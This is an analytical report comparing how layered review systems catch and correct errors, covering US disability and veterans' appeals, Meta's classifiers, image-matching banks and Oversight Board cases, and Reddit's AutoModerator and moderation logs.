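Judges put far more people in that last category. SSA had reviewers apply the examiners' approach to physical impairment claims that judges had granted between 1992 and 1995 after assessing functional capacity. The two groups disagreed about the most demanding work each person could do:

| Capacity for work | Reviewers using the examiners' approach | Judges who granted the claims |
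|---|---|---|
| Medium | 22% | 1% |
| Light | 56% | 8% |
| Sedentary | 15% | 25% |
| Less than the full range of sedentary work | 6% | 66% |

The sample contained only claims that judges had granted, so it probably exaggerates the gap across all claims. The Bellmon Report, a 1982 study, is a better test. Judges had originally allowed 64% of the cases it examined. Two groups of reviewers then looked at those cases, both with the same evidence. Those who followed the judges' approach would have awarded benefits in 48% of cases, and those who followed the examiners' approach in 13%, a gap of 35 percentage points that extra evidence can't explain.

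One suspected reason that examiners and judges decided claims differently was that they used different texts. Examiners followed a detailed operations manual, while judges worked directly from the statute, regulations and published rulings, which were shorter and less prescriptive. In a 1994 survey of both groups, more than half thought the examiners' strict use of the manual strongly affected how many claims succeeded. But the Bellmon researchers compared the written standards for deciding which impairments were too mild to count, and found them different though "not widely divergent". SSA later compared the manual with the law, regulations and rulings and found no substantive differences. GAO did not rule out the difference in texts as a cause, but the evidence for this is weaker than the adjudicators' opinions suggest.

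There is stronger evidence that state agencies and judges relied on different kinds of proof. In state agencies, medical staff assessed functional capacity and relied on laboratory results and other objective findings. Judges made the assessment themselves, called a medical expert in only 8% of the cases they granted, and gave more weight to pain, fatigue and the opinion of the applicant's own doctor. At both levels, the rule was that a doctor's opinion controlled the outcome if it was well supported and consistent with the other evidence, but judges seem to have found that condition satisfied more often.

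The agency's checks widened the gap. To control costs, SSA concentrated on reviewing examiners' awards, so refusing a claim was less risky for an examiner. The Appeals Council mostly reviewed judges' refusals, so granting a claim was less risky for a judge. Officials and outside experts told GAO that this encouraged examiners to refuse claims wrongly and judges to grant them wrongly. Warshawsky adds that judges also took longer to write a refusal than an award. These are different consequences of error, as described in the previous section, but here the organization had created them by accident.

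In the early 1980s, SSA tried to push judges toward fewer awards by aiming its reviews at those with high award rates. The judges' association sued, arguing that this threatened their independence. The award rate fell from 62% in 1981 to 55% in 1983 and rose again after the targeted reviews ended in 1984. Other factors could explain the fall, and a lower award rate does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions.

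Examiners also passed on too little of their reasoning. In about half of the appealed cases that depended on a complex issue, such as a conflict with the applicant's doctor, examiners did not explain in the state file how they had resolved it. Judges had to consider the state consultant's opinion, but they could give little weight to a conclusion without reasons. A content reviewer who receives a post with only a classifier's score has the same difficulty.

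### Reversals that are not contradictions

An examiner and a judge may reach different results on the same claim and both be right, because the judge often had information that the examiner did not. Applicants submitted new evidence in about three quarters of appealed cases, and 27% of judges' awards depended on it. State guidelines generally allowed 30 days to gather evidence, while judges had almost twice as long and could extend the deadline. Lawyers or other representatives attended 81% of hearings, and because lawyers were generally paid only if they won, they had good reason to look for more evidence. In about 10% of appeals, the applicant changed the main complaint from a physical impairment to a mental one.

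Declining health explains only part of why judges granted claims that state agencies had refused. Applicants' health could have worsened during the wait of almost a year for a hearing, but in 93% of awards the judge decided that the disability had begun before the agency's refusal.

The Bellmon researchers also tested how information affected the judges' decisions by removing some of it. Without the new documents, the judges' award rate fell from 46% to 31%. Removing the record of the applicant's testimony cut the rate by about 17 points. Added together, the two effects would bring it down to about 14%, close to the examiners' 13%, but they may well overlap, so this sum is only suggestive.

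Giving examiners the same file as judges probably would not have been enough to bring their decisions into line. In a later study, reviewers using the examiners' approach listened to recordings of applicants' testimony in 50 cases, and the testimony made little or no difference to them. Judges counted the applicant's credibility as a factor in 34% of a sample of awards. Fifty cases is a small sample, but the result fits the 1982 comparison. Both suggest that extra information closes the gap between examiners and judges only if both groups treat it as relevant.

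Users can also add information when they appeal a moderation decision, so a reviewer who restores a post has not necessarily contradicted the classifier that removed it. Reversals based on new information should not be counted as contradictions, but a company can still ask whether the classifier should have had that information.

### Process unification

In 1982 the Social Security Administration announced that it would issue a single set of standards for all levels, based on the examiners'. It was still trying to do so in the mid-1990s. Krause (2024), litigation director of an organization for claimants' representatives, attributes the eventual reform to class actions in several states over differences between the standards in use.

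SSA began the reform, which it called process unification, in 1994 so that similar cases would get similar decisions at every level. In 1996 the agency issued nine rulings that bound both examiners and judges. In one, it explained when to give special weight to the opinion of an applicant's own doctor. In another, it reminded judges that some decisions required a medical expert. In a third, it stated that a capacity for less than the full range of sedentary work should be relatively rare, although judges had been finding it in two thirds of the awards in the table above.

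SSA then gave 15,000 adjudicators and quality reviewers two days of training. Agency officials said it was the first time they had brought examiners and judges together to share their views. The whole programme had six parts, and GAO found that most of them had stalled by 2004:

| Plan | Result by 2004 |
|---|---|
| Put all policy in the same words for everyone | SSA did this for new guidance but dropped plans to revise older guidance and write one manual |
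| Clarify disputed policies | Nine rulings and three regulations; officials could not agree on a fourth regulation, about doctors' opinions |
| Train both levels continuously | Strong start, then low attendance; 18% of equipped state sites and 4% of equipped hearing offices logged on for one class |
| Have examiners explain decisions fully | SSA tested this together with other changes, so it could not isolate the effect |
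| Return appeals with new medical evidence to the state agency | Fewer than 9,000 cases in ten months, against a goal of 100,000 in a year; abandoned |
| Review judges' awards for policy problems | Reviewers faulted about 35% of 27,148 awards, but the exercise led to no new policy or training |

SSA defended its decision not to create a single manual, arguing that rewriting everything would have been a massive job and that the new guidance already covered the areas that caused most trouble. Some groups representing adjudicators agreed, but the Social Security Advisory Board wanted the agency to go further. SSA's argument is reasonable, since the comparisons of the old texts had found little difference between them.

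SSA's enforcement of the text it did unify is harder to defend. Groups representing state adjudicators told GAO that many states did not document decisions as the rulings required, because this took time and the states lacked the resources. SSA's quality reviewers did not have to return a poorly documented case unless the flaw could have made the decision wrong, so an examiner could ignore some of a binding ruling's documentation requirements and still pass review.

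SSA believed that consistency had improved. State agencies made 72% of all awards in 1996 and 77% in 2003, so more claims seemed to be decided correctly the first time. But each year's figure mixed different groups of applicants, so if hearing offices had worked more slowly one year, the state share would have risen without anyone deciding a case differently.

Case reviews were somewhat more encouraging. Reviewers using the examiners' standards considered 36% of judges' awards supportable in 1993–94 and 57% in 1999–2000. Better writing could account for some of this large increase, because the reviewers worked partly from the judges' written explanations. Over the same period, the share of appealed state refusals that reviewers considered supportable fell from 71% to 68%. Judges may have moved closer to the examiners' standards, but there is little sign that examiners' refusals became sounder.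 GAO recommended statistical analysis of the reviews, followed by studies in which both levels decide the same cases, so that the agency could find out which disagreements remained and why.

### Random checks at the veterans' board

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a similar chain of appeals. A veteran who disagrees with the department's decision on a claim can go to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges work for the department, and then to an independent court, the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court often remands cases, sending them back to the Board for more work.

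In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure its accuracy and reduce remands. Full-time staff attorneys read a sample of draft decisions before the Board issued them. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft. The problems they could catch included inadequate explanations, inaccurate documentation and unfair procedure.

The Board chose drafts for review at random, which created an experiment. Apart from chance, the reviewed cases should have differed from the others only in being reviewed, so any later difference in appeals or remands would show the review's effect. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the Board's records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the programme selected between 5% and 10% of drafts.

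Review had no appreciable effect on either outcome. The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the result. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the quality review office. He told the Stanford institute SIEPR, in *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, that the office was wasting talented attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

The Board's accuracy rate was the share of reviewed drafts without an error. For over a decade, the Board reported a rate between 91% and 95% to Congress and the public. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* points out that in 2018 the Board decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than the year before, and still reported 94%.

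### How a score stays high while cases come back

In fiscal year 2022, the Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts decided under its newer appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Over the preceding few years, the court sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023).

These figures do not necessarily contradict each other. Suppose veterans appeal 5 of every 100 decisions and the court remands 4 of them. The court's remand rate is 80%, but only 4% of all decisions are remanded. Veterans with a strong argument are presumably more likely to appeal, so the court sees an unrepresentative set of cases.

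The experiment produced a more damaging figure. When reviewers found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three quarters of the time. Selection may explain some of that too, but if the reviewers had been looking for the same flaws as the court, their approval should have been a much better sign that a decision would survive.

The main reason is probably how the reviewers define an error. To respect judges' discretion, they count only what the Board calls "undebatable" errors, and a majority of the reviewing attorneys and the head of their office must agree that there is one. But about three quarters of the court's reasons for remand concern inadequate explanations of the Board's findings. Lawyers can easily debate whether an explanation is adequate, so many of these flaws would not count against the Board's score.

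Earlier changes in the score also depended on what counted as an error. In 2002 GAO objected that the accuracy rate was too low because the Board counted formatting errors that would never lead the court to return a case. Leaving those out would have raised the 2001 rate to 92%. Excluding them made sense if the score was meant to predict remands, but the Board also needed to count the flaws that did cause remands.

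Doing so would have lowered its accuracy score. If reviewers flag 8 drafts in 100 and judges correct every one, the review can prevent at most 8% of remands, assuming that flagged drafts are no more likely than others to be remanded. If reviewers applied a stricter standard and flagged 50 drafts, the review could prevent up to half of remands, but reported accuracy would fall to 50%. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was ineffective "likely by design", because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), went further and argued that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress and other overseers with an appearance of accuracy.

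A remand does not prove that the veteran should have won. The Board told GAO that the statute does not define an adequate explanation, which gives the court wide discretion to return cases. Many remands come from mediation between the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers, without a judge examining the case, and outright reversals are rare. But court officials told GAO that the department generally acknowledges a legal or factual error in these agreements, or a need for more information. The veteran also has to wait for another decision.

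The Board previously did not check whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers found. A procedure adopted in December 2024 requires judges to respond to each memorandum, and Board officials report that most agree to make the correction, according to GAO. The Board also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", which is a more modest name. The most important change, however, would be for reviewers to start looking for the flaws the court finds. As of March 2025, the Board had hired a consultant to help it study the causes of common errors and remands.

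### Consistency and independence

None of this measures whether two judges at the Board would reach the same decision on the same claim. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had criticized VA for not assessing consistency among its adjudicators. In 2023, GAO recommended that the Board study how to evaluate consistency among its judges, and the Board refused. It argued that judges should be free from pressure and that some variation is proper when the facts differ. GAO replied that it wanted to identify misunderstandings and improve training, without forcing any judge to change a decision. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in 2025.

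The Board's worry has some basis, since SSA's targeted reviews ended in a lawsuit. But a study could give several judges the same closed files and report only the pattern of disagreement, which would put little pressure on anyone's pending cases. A platform can go further with its ordinary reviewers, since they have no judicial independence to protect. It would need to be more careful with an outside appeals body, whose value depends on its freedom to disagree with the company.

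The Board's experience also shows that sampling decisions at random is not enough. A platform that checks a random sample of its unchallenged bans could still report an inflated score if the team responsible for the bans decided what counts as a mistake. Someone outside that team should define what counts as a mistake, and the checkers should see the full record.

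## Reviewers, classifiers and image matching at Meta

Users of Facebook and Instagram can take a dispute with Meta to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on particular posts bind the company. The Board can also recommend wider changes, which Meta may reject but must answer. It questions Meta about how the moderation systems work, so its published decisions explain some failures in unusual detail. In one case, a classifier removed a post that the rules expressly allowed. In another, a harmless cartoon got into an image-matching bank. In a third, the systems correctly followed a flawed rule.

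### How a rule reaches the software

Meta calls its public rules the Community Standards. Their introduction describes "voice", people's freedom to express themselves, as a paramount value that the company limits to protect authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. Reviewers work from longer internal guidance that includes signals to look for and answers to known questions. Meta has separate internal guidelines for its chatbots.

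Reviewers also mark which policy guided each decision. In *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, a reply to one of the Board's policy advisory opinions, Meta says these labels improve both its classifiers and its lists of known violating content. The company deliberately sends reviewers the kinds of posts its classifiers handle badly, so that the new labels improve the classifiers on those posts.

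An image enters a matching bank more directly, because reviewers select it, and for banks that cover dangerous organizations two reviewers must agree, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). The image's hash then goes into a bank for one policy or part of a policy. Meta can set a bank to delete copies, cover them with a warning screen or leave them alone. It can check only new uploads or search everything already on the platform. Reviewers judging a banked image can also receive guidance from the bank, so an earlier verdict may influence the person who is supposed to check it.

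The last step in this process is an appeal, in which a reviewer, or sometimes software, looks at one post again. If the appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post, but the guidance, the classifier and the bank change only if someone has arranged to update them with the result.

### Nudity that the rule allowed

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, as part of an annual awareness campaign. Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post, although the Community Standards explicitly allowed nipples for breast cancer awareness. The user appealed, but Facebook, as Meta was then named, did not restore the post until December, after the campaign had ended and the Oversight Board had taken the case. According to the Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*,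 the company learned of the error only through the Board.

The public rules didn't match either. Instagram had its own shorter Community Guidelines, which allowed photographs of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness. The removal notice quoted those guidelines, so a user who checked them could reasonably have concluded the classifier was right.

The Board thought the classifier had failed to recognize the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese on the image. Meta disputed this in its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said that the classifier did take account of text on images, but that some people added such phrases to forbidden images to evade detection, so the classifier could not let through everything that mentioned breast cancer. It also had far fewer genuine awareness posts to learn from than violating nude images. Meta's explanation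 is plausible, and it describes a harder problem than the one the Board identified, because better text recognition alone would not solve it.

Meta also told the Board that it typically launches automated removal only when the software is at least as accurate as reviewers. A classifier can pass that test and still wrongly remove every image that an exception permits. If 1% of nude images fall under an exception, a classifier that removes every nude image is right 99% of the time. Reviewers who recognize the exception but make mistakes on 2% of all the images are right only 98% of the time.

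In July 2021 Meta improved its detection of breast cancer context in text. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, in one 30-day period in 2023 the improvement helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. Reviewers did not necessarily restore all of them. If each review took a minute, one person could do them all in about 42 hours. That is little work for one exception, but Meta's rules contain many exceptions and its users write in many languages.

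### One entry and 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an image in a bank of images linked to criminal organizations. Meta told the Board that a reviewer had added the image by mistake. When the user appealed, the company upheld the removal, this time under its policy on incitement to violence. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

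The bank had also removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, about 98%. Each successful appeal restored one copy, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, which could still remove others. Meta restored the remaining copies and cancelled the strikes only after the Board selected the case. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

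Around the time Meta removed the user's post, the number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert that Meta had already set up to notify an engineering team. A month later, nobody had reviewed and removed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for judging the content.

Requiring two reviewers to agree had not prevented the mistake either. If Meta followed its procedure, a second reviewer must have made the same error. Only 5 of the 215 appeal decisions, or about 2.3%, repeated it. If two reviewers each had that chance of error independently, both would misjudge the cartoon about once in 1,850 attempts. A company that judges enough images will still make such joint mistakes regularly, and shared guidance and time pressure probably make them more common.

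Meta explained in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that no single team ran the banks, so it could not fix them all at once. For some established banks, staff picked out entries with high appeal rates for possible review within 48 hours. Other teams were still building ways to find such entries. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. People can then review the entry again and move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects it from later false matches.

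A circuit breaker set to trip after five successful appeals would have had a 99% chance of tripping by the sixth appeal, given the cartoon's success rate. But a circuit breaker works only if people appeal. The post in the Board's case had been viewed three times, and a wrong entry that affects only a few obscure posts could stay in a bank for years.

CDT, a digital rights group, told the Board that Meta disclosed little about its banks (CDT, 2022). Meta and other companies also share a database of hashes to find terrorist material, and CDT could not tell whether Meta kept that database separate from its own banks. If a company copies a wrong hash from a shared database, someone has to correct the copy as well as the original.

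### A rule that the layers followed

*Shaheed* is an Arabic word commonly translated as "martyr". It can also refer to a soldier, an accident victim or a civilian who dies in a war, and it is also a personal name. Until 2024, Meta removed any post that it knew had used the word for someone on its confidential list of dangerous individuals, even in news reports and neutral discussion, which the policy otherwise allowed. The Oversight Board's *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) records Meta's view that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

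The Board gives the example of a post complaining about the state of a local road. If the road was named after someone on the list and its name included "shaheed", Meta's rule required reviewers to remove the post. The user could also receive a severe strike, which leads to suspension more quickly than an ordinary one. An appeal was unlikely to succeed because the second reviewer had to follow the same rule. Frequent successful appeals had exposed the mistake about the cartoon, but appeals would not reveal a bad rule that every reviewer applied correctly.

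Meta knew the rule removed harmless speech. It began a review in 2020 but could not settle on an alternative, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. That December, while the request was pending, Meta rewrote the public policy and dropped an example in which someone called a convicted terrorist a "martyr", or "shaheed" in the Arabic version. Moderators still had instructions to remove such posts, so users could lose their accounts under a rule that Meta no longer indicated publicly.

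In March 2024 the Board recommended that Meta remove posts containing the word only if they broke another rule or contained a signal of violence. It accepted three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, and a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Even then, the Board said, Meta should allow reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

The Board had commissioned research on more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after the Hamas-led attacks on Israel in October 2023, and only two of them supported Hamas. The researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, which weakens this evidence. A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or adopt a narrower change. Some of them stressed that terrorist groups do use the word to glorify killers, and others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the mistaken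 removals.

Meta did not immediately accept the main recommendation. It had proposed six signals of violence and wanted to know what would stay up if it used only three. Its policy and enforcement teams tested new guidance on real posts from countries where people often shared such content. In July 2024 Meta agreed to implement the recommendation in full, because initial results suggested the three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts.

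The Board's data team found that the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*. This is consistent with fewer removals, but news events could also have led more people to use the word. The analysis does not measure how many of the additional posts were harmless.

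SMEX, a digital rights organization, called Meta's response vague and objected that Meta still kept its lists of dangerous individuals and banned phrases secret. CyberWell instead argued in *Shaheed* that the looser rule could leave prohibited content online.

Meta also had to apply the new rule in its software. It told the Board that an Arabic-language classifier initially checks for violations of this policy. If that classifier was trained on labels that reviewers had applied under the old rule, it would keep treating the word as a violation until engineers changed the training data or overrode its results.

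### Where a correction stops

In the cartoon case, 210 correct decisions by reviewers did not remove one incorrect entry from the bank. A reviewer's verdict could add an image to the bank and so remove every copy of it, but a later verdict that the image was harmless restored only one copy. Meta had built software to detect the pattern of reversals, but it had not given anyone the authority and time to correct the bank.

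| Where the mistake is | What a successful appeal changes | What would fix the source |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's decision | The post | Nothing more, unless the verdict has reached a bank or training data |
| A matching bank | One copy | Deleting the entry and adding the image to an "ignore" bank |
| A classifier | One post and perhaps one training label | More examples of the exception, or a route to human review |
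| The reviewers' guidelines | Usually nothing, because appeals are unlikely to succeed | A policy decision, followed by new guidance and training data |

An automated system can also leave up content it should remove because a correction never reached it. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2024) describes a case in which someone reported an AI-generated image on Instagram as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the appeal. After the Board selected the case, Meta removed the post, disabled the account and added the image to a bank used to remove copies automatically. The bank could have removed copies earlier if someone had added the image.

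Meta's list of dangerous organizations and individuals has a similar weakness. Meta added fewer than 1,000 entries over the course of 2022 and used its process for taking entries off the list fewer than ten times. Some entries may well deserve to be permanent. But each outdated entry can cause content to be removed under several rules, and reviewers who apply those rules correctly will not discover that it is out of date.

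Spreading every correction automatically would be unwise. If one successful appeal deleted a bank entry, a single careless reviewer could let copies of a terrorist video back onto the platform. The circuit breaker is a reasonable compromise because it triggers human review only after several successful appeals. For child sexual abuse images, a company might keep the entry active during that review, since the harm from a wrongly released copy is much greater.

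### What the Board requested

The Board's recommendations concerned both the systems and the evidence Meta publishes about them.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person (2021) | Studied the feasibility; said reviewers already handled most appeals |
| Tell users when software made the decision (2021) | Agreed to test the effect of telling them |
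| Publish how many automated removals reviewers reverse (2021) | Wanted more time to choose suitable measures |
| Recheck bank entries with many successful appeals (2022) | Accepted in part, with different standards for each bank |
| Publish error rates for banks, by policy (2022) | Declined |
| Stop presuming that "shaheed" is a violation (2024) | Accepted in full after testing |
| Publish results that allow classifiers to be compared across languages or regions (2024) | Declined |

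Meta was more willing to change its systems than to publish their error rates. It argued that the error rate for one bank could mislead, because a later step may correct an earlier error. This is true of individual posts, but the cartoon case weakens the argument, because the bank still held the wrong entry even though the later step was right 98% of the time. An error rate for each bank would have revealed this problem, which a rate for the whole system could have hidden.

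Meta used to calculate its internal accuracy figures across the whole policy on dangerous organizations, so it could not tell how well it handled a particular kind of violation. By 2024 it had begun to measure different types of violation separately. The Board had also asked in 2021 for regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals, whether or not anyone had appealed them.

Meta opposed more context-sensitive rules mainly because they would be expensive and hard to apply consistently. For "shaheed", one alternative would have required Meta to establish that a post was reporting, condemnation or neutral discussion before allowing it. Meta expected this to be much harder to build, and the Board concluded that it would probably need far more human review and lead to many more errors. *Meta's broad-brush ban on Islamic term harmed free speech, board rules* (Axios, 2024) quotes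 a Meta spokesperson as saying that applying policies fairly at scale "brings global challenges".

The three signals of violence reduce that burden without treating every use of the word as praise. A classifier can detect a weapon in a photograph much more easily than it can determine the writer's opinion of the dead person. Posts that contain a signal still require that harder judgement. Meta gave the example of a photograph of a listed individual holding a weapon, which could illustrate a news report or a tribute.

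### Fewer automated searches and fewer contractors

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users instead. It also planned to focus automated searches on illegal and serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for someone to report a post before acting. It would also require greater confidence before its software removed anything. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

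That estimate implies 100,000 to 200,000 mistaken removals per million. It combines all policies, so it doesn't show which kinds of permitted content Meta removed most often. Requiring greater confidence should save some permitted posts, but a classifier will still remove posts that qualify for an exception if it wrongly gives them a high confidence score. Relying on reports also makes it more important that someone reads them, and nobody did in the case of the AI-generated image in 2024.

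In March 2026 Meta said it would use fewer outside reviewers and more AI for enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). It had started testing tools built on large language models. The new systems would first have to "consistently perform better" than existing methods, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today. People would still handle higher-level decisions, such as account appeals and reports to the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

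Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI performed about half of Meta's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described a plan to automate more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. That is different from replacing 90% of all reviewers, which is how Hutchinson's headline could be read.

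Meta's published evidence for the new systems comes from early tests. Besides the drop of over 60% in errors on adult sexual solicitation, daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* lists about 5,000 scam attempts stopped each day. The drop in errors is hard to interpret without the original error rate. It would bring a 10% rate below 4%, or a 1% rate below 0.4%. It also covers only one kind of violation, so it provides little evidence of how well the systems recognize exceptions for medical images or political cartoons.

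Meta publishes more data on penalties because of European law. In the appendix to its report on the Board's recommendations for the second half of 2025, Meta said it had partly met a request for figures on account restrictions by country, and pointed to its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which break these restrictions down by member state and reason. Those reports do not cover users in Brazil or Colombia, where the breast cancer and cartoon cases arose.

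Language models could help Meta enforce new rules sooner, because it can give the models revised guidance without first collecting thousands of new labels. But using one model throughout would make some mistakes harder to notice. Many of the 215 appeals over the Colombian cartoon probably went to different reviewers, and their repeated disagreement with the bank triggered the alert. A single model would probably have decided nearly all the appeals the same way. That would have revealed the mistake at least as quickly if the model was right, but if it was wrong, nearly all the appeals would have failed and Meta would have had no sign of a problem.

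## Keyword rules and human moderators on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. Its safety teams enforce a sitewide content policy, and volunteer moderators in each community set and enforce further rules, according to a report Reddit (2024) filed with the state of California. The person who restores a comment on Reddit can often rewrite the rule that removed it, whereas the Meta reviewer who restored the Colombian cartoon could not delete the bank entry that kept removing it.

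Many of Reddit's volunteer moderators rely on AutoModerator, a program that checks posts and comments against patterns the moderators have written. Some communities publish their moderation logs, so outsiders can count how often moderators overrule the program and each other.

### Patterns and actions

Reddit user Chad Birch built AutoModerator to help moderate the r/gaming community, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). Each rule pairs an action with a pattern, which may be a word, a phrase or a fact about the account, such as its age. The program can remove a matching post, hold it until a moderator approves it, or leave it up but report it to the moderators. It can also label the post or reply to it. AutoModerator made 58.9% of all removals on Reddit in 2021,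 according to company figures cited in *ModSandbox* (2023), which presents a tool for testing such rules.

Posts that AutoModerator holds or reports go into a moderation queue, along with users' reports and items from Reddit's spam detection. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators about this queue. Most said they regularly leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier decisions about the same item, none of which a keyword pattern uses.

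Suppose "zorb" is a slur for people from a neighbouring town, and a local community writes a rule to hold every comment containing it.

| Comment | What the rule does | What the moderators want |
|---|---|---|
| "Typical zorb, can't even park" | Holds it | Remove |
| "A boy at school called my daughter a zorb" | Holds it | Allow |
| "Has anyone tried zorbing down the hill?" | Holds it, if the pattern matches parts of words | Allow |
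| "Typical z0rb" | Lets it through | Remove |

The moderators can fix the third comment by matching only whole words, and the fourth by adding the new spelling. The second is harder to fix because exempting comments that contain "called" would also let through "I called him a zorb and he deserved it". If AutoModerator reported matches instead of holding them, the mother's comment would appear immediately, but the insults would also stay up until someone checked the queue.

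### Why moderators keep crude rules

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others, including moderators of r/politics and r/space. Jhaver told MIT Technology Review that word filters frustrate users when the offensive word is the subject of the discussion. In 2016, for example, a filter could remove posts discussing Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women, and users then had to ask a moderator to restore them.

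The volume of posts is one reason to tolerate these mistakes. Between March and October 2018, about 22% of submissions to Reddit were removed, some 17.4 million posts. If a rule holds 100 comments a day and 80 of them are insults, the moderators have to release 20. Without the rule, they would have to find the 80 insults among all the other comments. This is a good argument for holding comments for review, but a weaker one for removing them outright, because the users who wrote the other 20 may get their comments back only if they complain.

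Moderators also like being able to predict what a rule will do. According to *ModSandbox*, writing the conditions themselves gives them full control over the program and lets them explain its mistakes to members. "Your comment contained a word on our list" is a complete explanation, whereas a classifier's score wouldn't show the user what triggered it. Robert Peck, a moderator of r/pics and r/aww, told MIT Technology Review that he would be "lost without" AutoModerator, even though both communities are for sharing images, which it could not analyse. He used it to check titles for patterns such as a use of parentheses common among spam accounts.

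Maintaining the rules is harder than writing them. *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* (Venkatagiri, 2020) summarizes Jhaver and colleagues' finding that moderators needed audit tools to tune AutoModerator's performance and a place to share what they had built. Without an audit, moderators learn about bad removals mainly from the queue or complaints, and about missed insults when someone reports them.

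### Disputes in 24 communities

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) measured how often moderation decisions conflict, using logs from communities that had invited an account called publicmodlogs to republish their moderation actions. The study covered only approvals and removals in the 24 communities with the most data. The logs span five years, ending in November 2022, and contain 4,272,178 of these actions on about 3.7 million comments. The researchers counted 783 human moderators and 67 bots, identifying the bots by usernames containing strings such as "auto" or "bot". Bots took 44% of the actions.

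A case consisted of one comment and every action taken on it. The researchers counted a case as disputed if at least two different moderators had acted on it and their actions included both an approval and a removal. Bots counted as moderators, so a case was disputed if AutoModerator removed a comment and a person approved it. A case was not disputed if only one person acted on the comment, removing it and later restoring it. The researchers treated the last action as the correct one.

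Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions, which Alipour and colleagues describe as one case in seven. The share of cases is lower, because every disputed case contains at least two actions and most others contain only one. At most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 8%, could have been disputed.

This definition also counts some cases in which nobody disagreed. A moderator who writes a rule to hold doubtful comments expects to release some of them, but each release counts as a dispute with the bot. Moderators also act on whole threads at once. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because someone had put the entire thread under review, and restoring such a thread could reverse hundreds of removals that were meant to be temporary.

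### How often people reverse bots and each other

The share of disputes that began with a bot is less clear. Cases involving at least one bot accounted for 46% of the actions in disputed cases. But 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person, and only 8% began and ended with people. If these figures describe the same cases, disputes among people alone must have averaged at least 27 actions each, which is implausible.

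The totals allow a rough estimate of reversal rates under either figure, assuming that each dispute consists of one decision and one reversal:

| | If 46% of disputes involved a bot | If 87% ran from a bot to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Bots' actions that people reversed | about 7% | about 13% |
| People's actions that other people reversed | about 7% | about 1% |

Longer disputes would mean fewer cases and probably lower rates. The bots also act on things other than keywords, such as the number of user reports, so the first row only approximates the reversal rate for keyword rules. Either way, most of the bots' decisions stood, but it is unclear whether people reversed bots more often than they reversed each other.

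The direction of the reversals is clearer. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it had removed the comment 95% of the time. When a person acted first, they had approved it 69% of the time. If the last action was usually right, bots mostly erred by removing acceptable comments and people by approving bad ones. This pattern is expected when layers weigh errors differently. Here the moderators probably chose that difference, using a broad filter to stop comments and people to restore the acceptable ones.

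In 11,587 pairs of decisions where one human moderator reversed another, the second moderator had on average 51 days more experience than the first (95% confidence interval, 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. They may be right, but 51 days is a small difference among people who had often served for years, and junior moderators may also hesitate to overrule senior ones. Treating the last action as correct makes it impossible to separate the two explanations.

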